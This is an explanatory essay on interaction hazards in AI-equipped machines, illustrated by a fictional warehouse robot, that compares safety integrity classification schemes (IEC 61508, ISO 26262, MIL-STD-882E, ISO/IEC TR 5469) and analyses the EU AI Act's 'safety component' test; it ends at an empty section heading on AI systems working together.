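# Component-level safety classification and hazards from interactions between AI and the rest of a system

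## What is an interaction hazard, and how does it differ from a failed part?

Safety engineering tries to keep machines, vehicles and industrial plants from harming people or property. In much of this work, engineers divide a system into components, ask what would happen if each one broke, and take most care over those whose failure could hurt someone. Many standards express the result as an integrity level, a grade of how rigorously developers must build and check a given function. Another school analyses the system as a whole, drawing on system theory, which engineers developed after the Second World War for designs too complex to understand piece by piece. It holds that accidents also happen when every part does what its designers intended but the combined behaviour is dangerous. Such a hazard is an interaction hazard. The distinction matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because companies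 now build trained software into robots and vehicles, and someone has to decide how strictly to treat each AI function.

A loss is an outcome that a system's stakeholders will not accept, such as death, injury or serious damage. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for the hazard analysis method STPA, defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss in some worst-case surroundings. Leveson and Thomas separate the two because designers control only part of what produces a loss. The engineers of a nuclear plant cannot control the wind or move the nearest city, but they can prevent a release of radioactive material, so the release is the hazard.

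An interaction hazard is a hazard that arises even though every component involved meets its specification. A component is any part with its own specification, whether hardware, software, a trained model, or a person in a defined role. It fails when it does not do what its specification requires. Leveson and Thomas warn against listing "brake failure" as a hazard. The hazard is that the vehicle comes too close to an obstacle. A failed brake is only one possible cause, and an analyst who starts from it will easily overlook the others. A safety function is a function meant to prevent or reduce harm, such as an emergency stop.

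### A warehouse robot

In this fictional example, a robot carries goods around a warehouse. Its person detector, a neural network trained on images, reports anyone who comes into view. Its route planner chooses paths and speeds, up to 2.0 m/s, to move as many goods per hour as possible. Its brake slows it at 1.5 m/s². The brake begins to act 0.5 s after a person comes into view, which the specifications allow. At one corner, shelving hides a side aisle, and people step out of it as little as 2.0 m from the robot.

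During the reaction time *t* the robot keeps its speed *v* and covers a distance *vt*. Braking at a constant rate *a* then takes a further *v*²/2*a*. The stopping distance is the sum:

*vt* + *v*²/2*a*

| Case | Speed | Braking | Reaction distance | Braking distance | Total | Stops within 2.0 m? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate speed | 1.5 m/s | 1.5 m/s² | 0.75 m | 0.75 m | 1.50 m | Yes |
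| Top permitted speed | 2.0 m/s | 1.5 m/s² | 1.00 m | 1.33 m | 2.33 m | No |
| Moderate speed, worn brake | 1.5 m/s | 0.8 m/s² | 0.75 m | 1.41 m | 2.16 m | No |

At 2.0 m/s, the robot covers half of the 2.0 m to the person before the brake acts, and it is still moving at 1.0 m/s when it hits and injures them. This happens even though the detector reports the person on time, the brake delivers its 1.5 m/s², and the planner stays within its speed limit and picks a fast route, as designed.

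The worn brake in the last row leads to the same collision because a component no longer meets its specification. An inspector with a stopwatch and a tape measure could find that fault, but the same kind of inspection would find nothing wrong in the row above. In both rows, the hazard is that the robot is moving too fast to stop within the distance it has in clear view. This hazard exists whether or not anyone is there, so the robot is in the hazardous state every time it takes the corner at 2.0 m/s, even if the aisle stays empty for months.

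### Reliability and safety

The detector, brake and planner were all reliable in the engineering sense. Nancy Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) defines reliability as the probability that a component's behaviour will satisfy its specification over time and under given conditions. Her later book, *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), defines safety, by contrast, as the absence of accidents, which are events involving an unplanned and unacceptable loss. For a designer, this means keeping the system out of hazardous states. The book gives the example of a driver who brakes too late to avoid hitting the car in front. We wouldn't say the brakes had failed, because they worked, but stopping in time would have taken more than they were designed to do.

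More reliable parts would do little to help the robot. Even if the engineers retrained the detector until it never missed anyone, the robot would still need 2.33 m to stop from 2.0 m/s. A second brake that takes over when the first fails would never engage, because the first did not fail. A planner that better met its specification would increase the danger, because it would find more stretches of floor on which to run at full speed.

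A system can be unreliable but safe, too. A detector that mistakes cardboard boxes for people and halts the robot twenty times a shift is unreliable, but those halts injure nobody. *Engineering a Safer World* also describes cases where reliability and safety conflict. A stronger pressure tank ruptures less often, but when it does rupture, the pressure is higher and the damage greater.

This distinction rests on the claim that safety is an emergent property, which belongs to the parts in combination and not to any single part. Leveson gives the example of a valve in a plant. One can assess the valve's reliability by studying it alone, but "the safety of the valve" has no meaning until one knows what the valve is connected to. The same is true of the robot's planner. A speed of 2.0 m/s is a safe choice in an aisle with 3 m of clear view.

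Component failures still matter, as the worn brake shows. Interaction hazards add to the things that can go wrong, and finding out how much they add requires looking at accident records.

### From Perrow to Leveson

The idea that the arrangement of a system can cause accidents comes mainly from the sociologist Charles Perrow. He wrote a position paper on the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In *Getting to Catastrophe* (Perrow, 2012), he recalls deciding quickly that the explanation lay in a dimension of organisations that nobody had explored. His book *Normal Accidents* followed in 1984.

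In Perrow's theory, interactive complexity is the potential for parts to affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily understand. Tight coupling, his second property, means that a change in one part spreads quickly to others, leaving little slack in which to intervene. The encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* describes a chemical plant as complex if it uses waste heat from one stage to warm another. An assembly line is not complex in this sense, because a fault in the middle will not combine unexpectedly with one near the end. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a dean can delay or retract a bad decision. In a system that is both complex and tightly coupled, two or more small failures, each easy to handle alone, can combine and cascade past the safeguards. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because the vulnerability is built into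 the system, even if they are rare. He concluded that society should abandon, scale back or completely redesign the systems whose accidents could be catastrophic.

Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, adopted Perrow's term "system accident" but dropped his condition that parts fail, if only in small ways. Her examples include a chemical reactor in England that overheated while its control computer followed its instructions exactly. STAMP, the accident model in the 2004 paper, treats accidents as a control problem. They occur when the system does not adequately handle component failures, outside disturbances or unsafe interactions among components. Preventing them means identifying the constraints the system's behaviour must obey and making sure that something enforces them. STPA is the hazard analysis method built on this model. The warehouse collision is a system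 accident in Leveson's sense but not in Perrow's, because nothing in it failed and its three components and one line of algebra are simple enough to understand.

Interaction hazards and failed parts also differ in what engineers can do about them. Perrow thought that accidents caused by interactions are unavoidable in some systems. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) credits him with identifying the right risk factors but calls his conclusion too pessimistic, because he considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy, meaning duplicate parts and added safety devices. The paper accepts his case against redundancy, which adds complexity. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, for example, a piece of metal installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant. But engineers have other remedies, many of which make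 a system simpler. They can replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, loosen the coupling between parts, or fit interlocks that make a dangerous combination impossible.

This criticism is a little hard on Perrow, who did recommend redesigning systems to have simpler interactions and looser coupling. Dulac and colleagues also concede that engineers usually cannot predict every accident scenario in a complex system. The remaining dispute is about systems that stay complex and tightly coupled because of the benefits. Perrow argues that nobody can foresee all the ways in which the parts of such a system will combine. Leveson answers that nobody needs to, provided the designers can rule out the hazardous state itself. A rule that the robot must always be able to stop within its clear view prevents the collision whether the excessive speed comes from the planner, a software update or an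 impatient supervisor. The rule also makes the robot slower, and Dulac and colleagues admit that engineers cannot settle how much risk to accept in exchange for efficiency.

Leveson seems to have the stronger argument about hazards that someone has identified, but Perrow's pessimism still holds for the rest. His thesis is also hard to test against disasters, because he counted an accident as normal only if everyone involved had tried very hard to be safe. He excluded both Chernobyl and Fukushima on that ground.

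### "Then some specification was wrong"

Many engineers will object that a planner allowed to take a blind corner at 2.0 m/s has a bad specification, so a part was defective after all and a special category of hazard is unnecessary.

Two reputable definitions allow the collision to be called a failure. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) counts a service as having failed if it departs from its specification, and also if "this specification did not adequately describe the system function". Electropedia's entry *systematic failure* (2014), taken from an international standard on functional safety, covers failures that follow deterministically from a cause and that only a change to the design, procedures, documentation or the like can remove. A short commentary on an aviation case, *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, goes further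 and suggests that the interface between two parts can itself count as a part, which would make every bad interaction a defect in some component.

This is a fair point about words, and Leveson largely agrees with its substance. In the lecture slides *Applying Systems Thinking to Safety Requirements*, Leveson attributes most software-related accidents to flawed requirements, and notes that software can implement its requirements correctly while those requirements omit some behaviour that safety depends on. The narrower meaning of failure is still more useful here because it separates two situations that call for different work. Testing a component against its specification will expose a worn brake, but a planner whose specification lacks a rule about corners will pass the same test.

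The objection is weaker still because no one specification is clearly the wrong one. Any of four changes would prevent the collision: capping the planner at 1.8 m/s, fitting a brake that can decelerate at 2.0 m/s², reducing the reaction time to 0.33 s, or moving the shelves to open up 2.33 m of view. Each would put the blame on a different document. The error lies in the relation between four quantities: the speed set by the planner, the deceleration of the brake, the reaction time of the detector and its electronics, and the view the building allows. Treating interfaces as parts does not solve this, since no interface between two components contains all four numbers. According to Leveson and Thomas, part-by-part analysis assumes, among other things, that one can examine interactions in pairs and then add up the results.

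Even if a specification was wrong, we still have to explain how anyone would have known before the collision, when each team could compare its component with its specification and find a match. To find the missing requirement, someone has to start from the whole robot, write down that it must always be able to stop within its clear view, and ask which component will enforce that. The answer is probably the planner, which then has to obey a safety constraint even though its purpose is still throughput. Anyone can write that requirement after an accident, so the practical question is which procedure would have produced it beforehand, and whether a procedure that examines functions one at a time could have. A competent engineer who happened to put the robot's four numbers on one sheet of paper would see the problem in a minute, but in a larger system there may be nobody who knows which numbers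 to compare.

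## How does classifying functions and components by safety relevance work?

Companies that build dangerous machines have a procedure for writing safety requirements before an accident, which usually involves assigning safety levels to functions and components. An analyst lists the hazards of the whole machine and rates how severe and how likely the harm from each could be. For each hazard, the analyst identifies a function that guards against it and assigns that function a level, which is higher when the risk is greater. The components that carry out the function inherit its level. The level determines how much work their developers must do, including which reviews and tests they run and how independent the people checking the results must be. If a function doesn't guard against any hazard and its failure wouldn't hurt anyone, it gets no level and its developers follow ordinary commercial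 practice.

### Safety integrity levels

Much of this practice comes from IEC 61508, an International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standard for electrical and electronic systems that carry out safety functions. Its grades, called safety integrity levels (SILs), run from 1 to 4. Each level corresponds to a range for the likelihood of dangerous failures, which leave the safety function unable to do its job.

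| Level | Functions needed at most once a year: probability of failing when needed | Functions needed more often, or all the time: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The table's limits of 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ represent what relatively complex systems can achieve at present, according to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the standard's third edition.

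Failure rates make sense for hardware that breaks down at random. Software fails because of design mistakes, which are present from the start and cause a failure whenever certain inputs occur. According to IEC's draft, nobody can generally put a probability on such mistakes, but a company may claim the target failure rate for a SIL once it has met all the requirements for that level. A SIL 3 claim for software is therefore mostly a claim about how people developed it, even though it is expressed as a failure rate.

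A SIL applies to a whole safety function. If a guard must stop a motor when a hand comes near, the SIL covers the combination of the sensor, the logic and the switch that cuts the power. Under IEC's draft, applying the standard to one part of a function does not give that part a final SIL, though engineers speak of a "SIL 2 sensor". The draft doesn't require a particular method for choosing the level. Analysts often use a matrix of the severity of harm against its probability, as Becker, Junginger and colleagues (2021) describe in *AI at work*, a survey of workplace standards.

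The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. IEC closed the final vote on the hardware part of the third edition on 13 November 2026. The 61508 Association, an industry group, expects the new edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

### Cars, aircraft and weapons

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles. Its automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) run from A to D. QM, for "quality management", is below A and means that normal development practice is enough. The analyst scores each hazardous event on three scales. Severity runs from S1 to S3. Exposure, from E1 to E4, is how often the vehicle is in a situation where the event would be dangerous. Controllability, from C1 to C3, is how hard it would be for the driver or others to avoid the harm. The standard uses a lookup table to combine the scores, but adding the three digits gives the same result. A total of 10 is D, 9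 is C, 8 is B, 7 is A, and anything lower is QM. A steering lock that engages at motorway speed scores S3, E4 and C3, so preventing it is an ASIL D task.

This calculation does not use failure rates. Van Eikema Hommes (2012) counted this as a strength of ISO 26262 over IEC 61508 in *Assessment of the ISO 26262 Standard*, a set of slides from a US Department of Transportation research centre. However, estimates of exposure can be subjective, and Van Eikema Hommes recommended considering severity alone. The current edition of ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (ISO, 2018), is the second. ISO is preparing a third, and opened the ballot on a draft of its part 8 on 14 October 2026.

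Civil aviation starts from severity. As Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) explain in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, engineers define the aircraft's main functions before considering its architecture. In a functional hazard assessment, they then rate the loss of each function from "no safety effect" to "catastrophic". That rating, together with any protection the architecture provides, sets a development assurance level from E (lowest) to A (highest), which determines how much the developers must prove. DO-178C, the aviation software standard, sets 71 objectives for software at level A, 26 at level D and none at level E. However, the standard does not cover hazard identification. Van Eikema Hommes (2016), in *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems*, points out that software teams receive their safety requirements from system engineers, and that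 DO-178C gives no guidance on identifying additional requirements at lower levels of the design.

For software, the US Department of Defense's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, replaces likelihood with the degree of control that the software has. LDRA, which sells software testing tools, quotes the reason: the reliability of software "cannot be estimated in the same manner as hardware". According to slides from the US National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA), the analyst starts with an identified hazard, decides how much control the software has over it, and combines that with the hazard's severity to get a criticality index from 1, the most demanding, to 5.

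| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous: no safeguard or person can step in to prevent the accident | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous: independent safeguards or an operator have time to step in | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant: the command needs a further step, with independent backups | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential: the software only informs an operator's decisions | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
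| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, engineers analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and do in-depth safety testing. At index 4 they only run safety-specific tests, and at index 5 they don't have to do anything further. The current version is the Department of Defense's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), which lightly amends the 2012 text. In 2024, a Pentagon working group presented slides through NDIA that list revising the standard, adopting a non-government one, and cancelling it as possible outcomes.

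### Where AI fits

Engineers designed these schemes mostly for hand-written software. ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), is a non-binding technical report that offers a way to classify AI before applying the schemes. The analyst first determines the usage level, which depends on what the AI does in relation to a safety function.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Warehouse example |
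|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, and able to make its decisions automatically | A person detector that triggers the brake |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, but without making those decisions | A model that diagnoses brake wear |
| B1, B2 | A tool for developing the safety-related system, which can (B1) or cannot (B2) then decide automatically | A tool that drafts code for the brake controller |
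| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A route planner whose choices lead to more emergency stops |
| D | Outside the safety function, and separated well enough not to affect it | A model that forecasts next week's orders |

The other half of the scheme is a technology class, which reflects how well engineers know how to assure the AI. They can develop and review a class I technology under existing functional safety standards. For class II, those standards are not enough, but engineers can fill the gaps with additional methods. For class III, nobody has yet identified a sufficient set of methods. A small decision tree that an engineer can read from top to bottom might well be class I, while an image-recognition network like the robot's detector is class II at best.

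ISO and IEC are turning this guidance into requirements in a successor, TS 22440, which they do not appear to have published yet. The German standards body DIN lists part 1, the requirements, as a project on its page *Artificial intelligence*. The comment period on a committee draft of part 3, a set of application examples, closed on 11 April 2026, according to the catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. The draft third edition of IEC 61508 covers class I algorithms by itself but class II algorithms only in combination with TS 22440. If the new edition is published before TS 22440, it will refer a company with a class II detector to requirements that are still in draft.

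### Classifying the warehouse robot

A real warehouse robot would come under machinery standards such as ISO 13849 or IEC 62061 (latest version published in March 2026), but the scoring for cars illustrates the same principle and is easier to follow. One event to score is "the robot does not stop for a person who steps out". A heavy robot could break bones (S2), people walk the aisles for much of every shift (E4), and someone who steps out 2.0 m ahead of a robot moving at 2.0 m/s has about a second to get away (C3). The scores add up to 9, which means ASIL C.

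The detector has to see the person and the brake has to stop the robot, so both inherit the level. The detector team must show how rarely the detector misses anyone. (Whether a test can establish that for a trained network is a separate problem.) The brake team must show that the brake maintains its deceleration of 1.5 m/s² between inspections. This work is good at catching faults like the worn brake in the earlier example.

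The planner is harder to classify. An analyst could reason that it only sets the robot's route and speed, and that the detector and brake will protect anyone in the way, so the planner has no protective role and is QM.

A more cautious analyst would consider what happens if the planner malfunctions and commands, say, 3.0 m/s. The robot would then need 4.5 m to stop, which is plainly dangerous, so the team assigns ASIL C to the requirement that the planner, or a simple speed limiter placed after it, never exceed 2.0 m/s. But even though the team has proved that the planner respects this limit, the robot still hits the person at the corner, because 2.0 m/s is already too fast there.

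An analyst who has compared the stopping distance with the view at the corner will write the right requirement and can then assign it a level. The level adds confidence that the planner will meet the requirement, but it doesn't help the analyst identify the requirement.

MIL-STD-882E does somewhat better here because its categories concern control rather than failure. The planner sets the robot's speed, so it would be hard to argue that it has no safety impact. To choose between categories 1 and 2, the analyst must also decide whether the detector and brake have time to intervene, which properly requires the stopping-distance calculation. But an analyst in a hurry could choose category 2 simply because the robot has a detector and a brake. TR 5469 allows a similar mistake. A planner that affects how well the brake can protect people belongs in level C, but an analyst who checks only that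 the planner's software runs on a separate computer could put it in level D.

A system can enter a hazardous state far more often than its components fail. Suppose the detector and brake together just reach SIL 2, with 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. A fleet of 100 robots, each running 6,000 hours a year, would then have 0.6 such failures a year. If each robot also takes a blind corner at full speed ten times an hour, the fleet enters the hazardous state six million times a year, none of which count as failures.

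### Where interactions drop out

These standards do take the whole system into account. In all of them, engineers analyse hazards before they assign levels. IEC's draft requires a safety strategy to cover all the safety-related systems in combination, as well as the influence of people. Under ISO 26262, engineers must define the item they are analysing before they look for its hazards. The general machinery standard, ISO 12100, has three tiers of risk reduction, which Becker and colleagues list as inherent safety, then protective devices, then information for users. A designer who follows that order would consider slowing the robot down before buying a better detector.

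The standards also require checks on how parts affect each other. Engineers must look for common cause failures, in which a single event disables two parts at once, such as dust blocking both of a robot's cameras. The third edition of IEC 61508 adds requirements on these failures to its volume on hardware. Engineers must also show freedom from interference, so that an unrated program cannot, for example, overwrite the memory of a rated one on the same computer. Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), a consultancy's guide, reports that the new edition also updates the techniques for showing this freedom. Under ISO 26262, two parts developed to ASIL B can share an ASIL D duty only if they are sufficiently independent.

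These checks catch many dangerous interactions, but only those in which something fails. ISO 26262 defines freedom from interference as the absence of cascading failures, where a fault in one element causes another to fail. The planner's request for 2.0 m/s doesn't corrupt memory or delay signals, and the detector and brake keep working correctly, so the planner passes the checks.

The larger gap comes earlier, when analysts list the hazards. ISO 26262 defines hazards in terms of "malfunctioning behaviour", which means a failure or behaviour that departs from the design intent. Van Eikema Hommes warns that this definition may leave out unsafe interactions between systems that each perform their intended function. The standard's scope includes interactions only between malfunctioning systems, and it excludes the systems' "nominal performance". ISO's draft for the third edition keeps both phrases.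 Functional hazard assessment in aviation has a similar focus, because it starts from the loss of a function. MIL-STD-882E defines a hazard more widely, as any condition that could lead to an accident, and Van Eikema Hommes reads this as including unsafe interactions. Yet its functional hazard analysis also considers what happens when the system does not perform a specified function. An analyst who works this way has no hazard to record for a planner that performs its function well.

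A defender of ISO 26262 could reply that the relevant intent is that of the whole item. Nobody intends a robot to run into people, so the collision is a malfunction of the robot even if every part worked. This reading seems reasonable, and a good analyst probably works that way already. But somebody still has to think of the corner, and a worksheet that considers each function in turn as lost, late or wrong does not prompt them to.

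According to Delseny and colleagues, automotive engineers revising ISO 26262 between 2016 and 2018 saw that a function's limitations could violate a safety goal even when nothing in the vehicle had failed. They wrote a separate standard, ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality". It sorts driving scenarios into known and unknown, safe and unsafe, and has developers search for the unsafe ones until the remaining risk is acceptable. A blind corner fits this scheme because it explores scenarios and does not depend on labelling components.

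Interactions can be missed again when the requirements are divided among separate teams. The detector's supplier receives a time limit and a level, the brake's supplier receives a deceleration and a level, and neither sees the other's number. Engineers test the assembled machine, but mainly against the safety requirements written at the start, so they aren't obliged to test an interaction that those requirements omit. Buying certified parts makes this worse if the buyer treats the certificate as proof that the new machine is safe. In the 2012 slides, Van Eikema Hommes cautioned against standard levels for car components for this reason.

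### What labels do well

Despite these gaps, engineers use labels mainly because they are quick to assign. A car or an aircraft has far more functions than any team could examine in depth, but an analyst can score a hazardous event in a short meeting. If everything had to meet the standard of ASIL D, the same reviewers would have to examine the seat heating as rigorously as the steering. A rough ranking that is right most of the time leaves them much more time for the functions where a failure would kill someone.

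Labels also make clear what each company must do. A carmaker can write "ASIL B" into a contract, and the supplier knows what evidence it must deliver without understanding the whole car. An outside assessor can check whether the evidence exists. Van Eikema Hommes found that by 2012 the industry regarded ISO 26262 as necessary, many companies had at least tried it on pilot projects, and General Motors had used it on the battery of the Chevrolet Volt. Companies complained about the paperwork, wanted manufacturers and suppliers to harmonise their levels, and doubted that the prescribed software methods were enough to guarantee safety.

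Labels also encourage simple designs. Because high levels are expensive to meet, engineers have a reason to move the safety duty out of a large, complicated component and into a small one that they can check thoroughly. For the robot, this might be a speed limiter of a few dozen lines of code that computes the highest speed from which the robot can stop within its clear view. The planner could then be as complicated as its developers like, even a neural network that nobody fully understands. TR 5469 covers this arrangement, in which a safety function without AI guards equipment that an AI controls. It is probably the classification approach's best solution to the problem of the planner, provided that the limiter's formula is right.

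Reduced scrutiny of components labelled QM also makes a mistaken label hard to correct. Suppose the planner's top speed had originally been 1.5 m/s, at which the corner is safe. Labelling the planner QM would have looked reasonable, and no accident would have contradicted it. A year later, the planner team raises the limit to 2.0 m/s to move more goods per hour. IEC 61508 has a procedure for modifying safety-related systems, but the planner isn't classified as one, so the team can release the update after its ordinary tests without telling the people responsible for the detector and the brake.

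## Does the EU AI Act's "safety component" test reach interaction hazards?

In the European Union, whether an AI function is relevant to safety is now a legal question as well as an engineering one. The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" AI systems. An AI system built into a product can be high-risk under the Act's product rules only if it is a "safety component". A company developing a robot's route planner therefore has to determine whether the planner is a safety component before it knows which rules apply.

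The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (8 July 2026) amends the definition of "safety component" because the old one was unclear and risked classifying more systems as high-risk than the dangers justified. The revised test still covers most AI components that could contribute to an interaction hazard, since a component with enough influence to do so is usually also dangerous when it malfunctions. But it can miss a component whose normal behaviour is already as dangerous as its worst malfunction.

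### Two routes, an exclusion and an override

Under Article 3(14) of the Act, a component qualifies as a safety component if it fulfils a safety function for the product or if its "failure or malfunctioning" endangers people or property. The Omnibus keeps both criteria and specifies that a component fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. The provider, usually the company that develops the AI system and puts it on the market, sets that purpose through its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The first criterion therefore depends largely on how the provider describes its product, while the second depends on the consequences of failure, regardless of that description.

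Article 6 has two new paragraphs on AI systems whose purpose is something other than safety. Article 6(1a) excludes AI used solely for the "non-safety related aspects" of convenience, automation, quality control, better performance and the like. Article 6(1b) overrides that exclusion for any AI system whose failure or malfunctioning would endanger health and safety.

The warehouse robot's person detector exists to prevent injuries, so it qualifies by the first route. The planner also qualifies, under Article 6(1b), because a malfunction might make it command a dangerous 3.0 m/s. Without that provision, Article 6(1a) would appear to exclude it, since its purpose is to move goods quickly. Labelling the planner as ordinary software because it has no protective role would therefore be a legal mistake, even if a hasty reading of the engineering standards seems to allow it.

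The override also has a gap, because it mentions health and safety but not property. Suppose an AI system saves energy by adjusting the cooling in an unstaffed store, and a malfunction would ruin the goods without endangering anyone. Article 3(14) makes the system a safety component, Article 6(1a) arguably excludes it, and Article 6(1b) doesn't restore it. A court could avoid the contradiction by treating the protection of goods as a safety-related aspect, but the text doesn't settle the point.

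### Third-party assessment and the start dates

A safety component is high-risk only if it belongs to a product covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I of the Act, such as those on lifts, toys, medical devices and gas appliances. That law must also require a third-party conformity assessment, in which an independent body checks the product. Some of these laws let manufacturers check their own products if they follow harmonised standards, which are officially recognised European standards. The Omnibus confirms that manufacturers may still do this when the product contains high-risk AI. A new Article 6(1c) excludes products that need a third-party assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

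This condition uses the product's risk category under existing law, which legislators set for whole types of product. So a simple device keeps the category it had when it was sold, even if its owner later connects it to something dangerous.

The rules for AI in products apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than first planned. For high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, the rules apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Missing standards are one reason for the delay. According to European Parliament Research's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the standards bodies had published one harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

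Models already on the market when the rules start to apply, including new units of those models, are exempt until their design changes significantly. This condition suits interaction hazards poorly because they can arise without a design change. If a building's owner starts sending delivery robots through a lift, the AI that controls the lift's doors operates in new conditions, but its provider has no new duties under the Act because the AI's design has not changed.

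### The Commission's examples

The most detailed explanation of the test is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The consultation on the draft closed on 23 July. Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, reports that the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, but it does not appear to have done so by early December.

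The draft predates the Omnibus and quotes the previous wording of Article 3(14), but its explanation of "safety function" matches almost word for word the definition legislators added in July. It also reaches the same result as Articles 6(1a) and 6(1b), since it treats an optimiser as a safety component if a malfunction would matter for the product's safety. The final version still needs to explain when a company uses a system "solely" for aspects unrelated to safety, and what happens when only property is at risk.

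The Commission's examples of the second route include these:

| AI system | Intended purpose | What a malfunction could cause | Safety component? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combustion optimiser in a household gas appliance | Energy efficiency | Carbon monoxide, explosion or fire | Yes, if the appliance's design allows this |
| Smart thermostat | Comfort and energy efficiency | Discomfort or higher bills | No, unless a malfunction could endanger someone |
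| Lane assistance in a car | A better experience for the user | Unexpected steering and a collision | It can be |
| Targeting system for a crop sprayer | Economical use of chemicals | Chemicals sprayed near people | It can be |

None of these can be classified from the AI software alone. The combustion optimiser qualifies only if the rest of the appliance would not stop its error from causing a fire or a gas leak. A thermostat that is harmless in most homes might not be in others, and the draft mentions children and vulnerable users as a reason to consider foreseeable conditions of use. In general, the European Commission wants providers to consider the product's hazards and how much the AI influences them, which requires knowing what the component is connected to. This is much closer to Leveson's view of safety than the phrase "safety component" suggests.

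### Can an output that meets the specification be a malfunction?

The planner's specification allows it to command 2.0 m/s at the blind corner. If "malfunctioning" means departing from the specification, the second route does not cover that command, even if it leads to injuries.

There is a good case for this narrow reading. In ordinary speech, a machine malfunctions when it doesn't work as it should, and Article 3(14) pairs the word with "failure". The malfunctions listed in the draft are false positives and false negatives, lost availability, unstable or drifting performance, late outputs, and misclassifications that lead to hazardous control decisions. In all of these, the AI has got something wrong or stopped working properly. The draft also names "failure modes and effects" as key evidence. Legislators amended the Act to keep the category small, and Article 6(1a) would exclude very little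 if every output that contributed to an accident counted as a malfunction.

But the same list also supports a broader reading. A detector's specification might allow it to miss one person in a thousand. Each miss would still be a false negative, which the draft lists as a malfunction. A model can drift because the world has changed, even if its software has not. The European Commission also counts malfunctions caused by outside influences, such as an unforeseen data format, which a specification is unlikely to cover.

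The crop sprayer is the strongest example. Its purpose is to use chemicals economically, and the danger the draft describes is "not adequately accounting for the presence of nearby persons". A system designed only to find weeds would behave this way even when working as designed. Most engineers would call that a missing requirement, but the Commission lists it as a failure or malfunction.

The examples best fit a reading between these two, in which an output is a malfunction if it is wrong for the product's actual situation, even if the component's specification allows it. For example, a thermostat that has learned that a flat is empty at weekends might let it cool to 10 °C on a Saturday when an elderly relative is staying there. The thermostat would be following the routine as designed, but its output would be wrong for that flat on that day. The planner's speed of 2.0 m/s at the corner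 is wrong in the same sense. On this reading, the music recommender in a toy, another of the draft's examples, still isn't a safety component, so Article 6(1a) still has some purpose.

An interaction hazard may involve no single output that anyone can call wrong. In the corner example, one could blame the brake as easily as the planner's speed. This difficulty matters less for classification than for blame, because several components can be safety components at once. Still, the Court of Justice would start from the Act's wording, which favours the narrow reading somewhat more than the draft does.

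For most components, the choice of reading does not change the classification. Providers classify a system before selling it by asking what would happen if it malfunctioned, and they do not need to know how an accident will actually happen. The planner qualifies because it could command 3.0 m/s, even if the only accident it ever causes happens at a permitted speed.

The two readings give different results when something else limits the damage a malfunction can do. Suppose the engineers fit a limiter that caps the robot's speed at 2.0 m/s. The draft defines endangerment as an increase in hazard, and a faulty planner now takes the corner no faster than a working one. On the narrow reading, the provider could argue that a malfunction adds no danger and that the planner is therefore not a safety component. The provider would still have to rule out other harm, such as a faulty planner sending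 the robot into an area reserved for people. If it succeeded, a sensible precaution would have removed the planner from the high-risk rules without changing the hazard at the corner. The Act would not cover the limiter either, because a fixed speed cap is not AI.

Even the broadest reading of the test depends on someone noticing the corner, and a provider who lists only the ways the planner could fail will probably miss it.

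### Critical infrastructure

Annex III also uses the term "safety component", for AI that helps to run road traffic, digital infrastructure, or supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. Here the European Commission proposes a narrower test, under which the AI must itself directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure. Systems that only inform, organise or optimise would not qualify. Under the proposal, providers should also consider whether a backup could prevent the harm.

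This is hard to reconcile with Article 3(14), which includes the malfunction route with no exception for infrastructure. The draft's examples also apply the narrower test inconsistently. The draft treats a system that prioritises some road users over others as high-risk, partly because a malfunction could cause gridlock and accidents at junctions. It does not treat a traffic analytics platform as high-risk, because the platform only provides insights and does not directly trigger changes in traffic management.

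For interaction hazards, this is an unfortunate place to narrow the test. Electricity networks are a standard example of the tight coupling that worried Perrow, and an AI optimiser can push one close to its limits while performing well. Under the draft, an optimiser with no protective role would fall outside the category, even if its malfunction could contribute to physical harm.

### AI systems that work together

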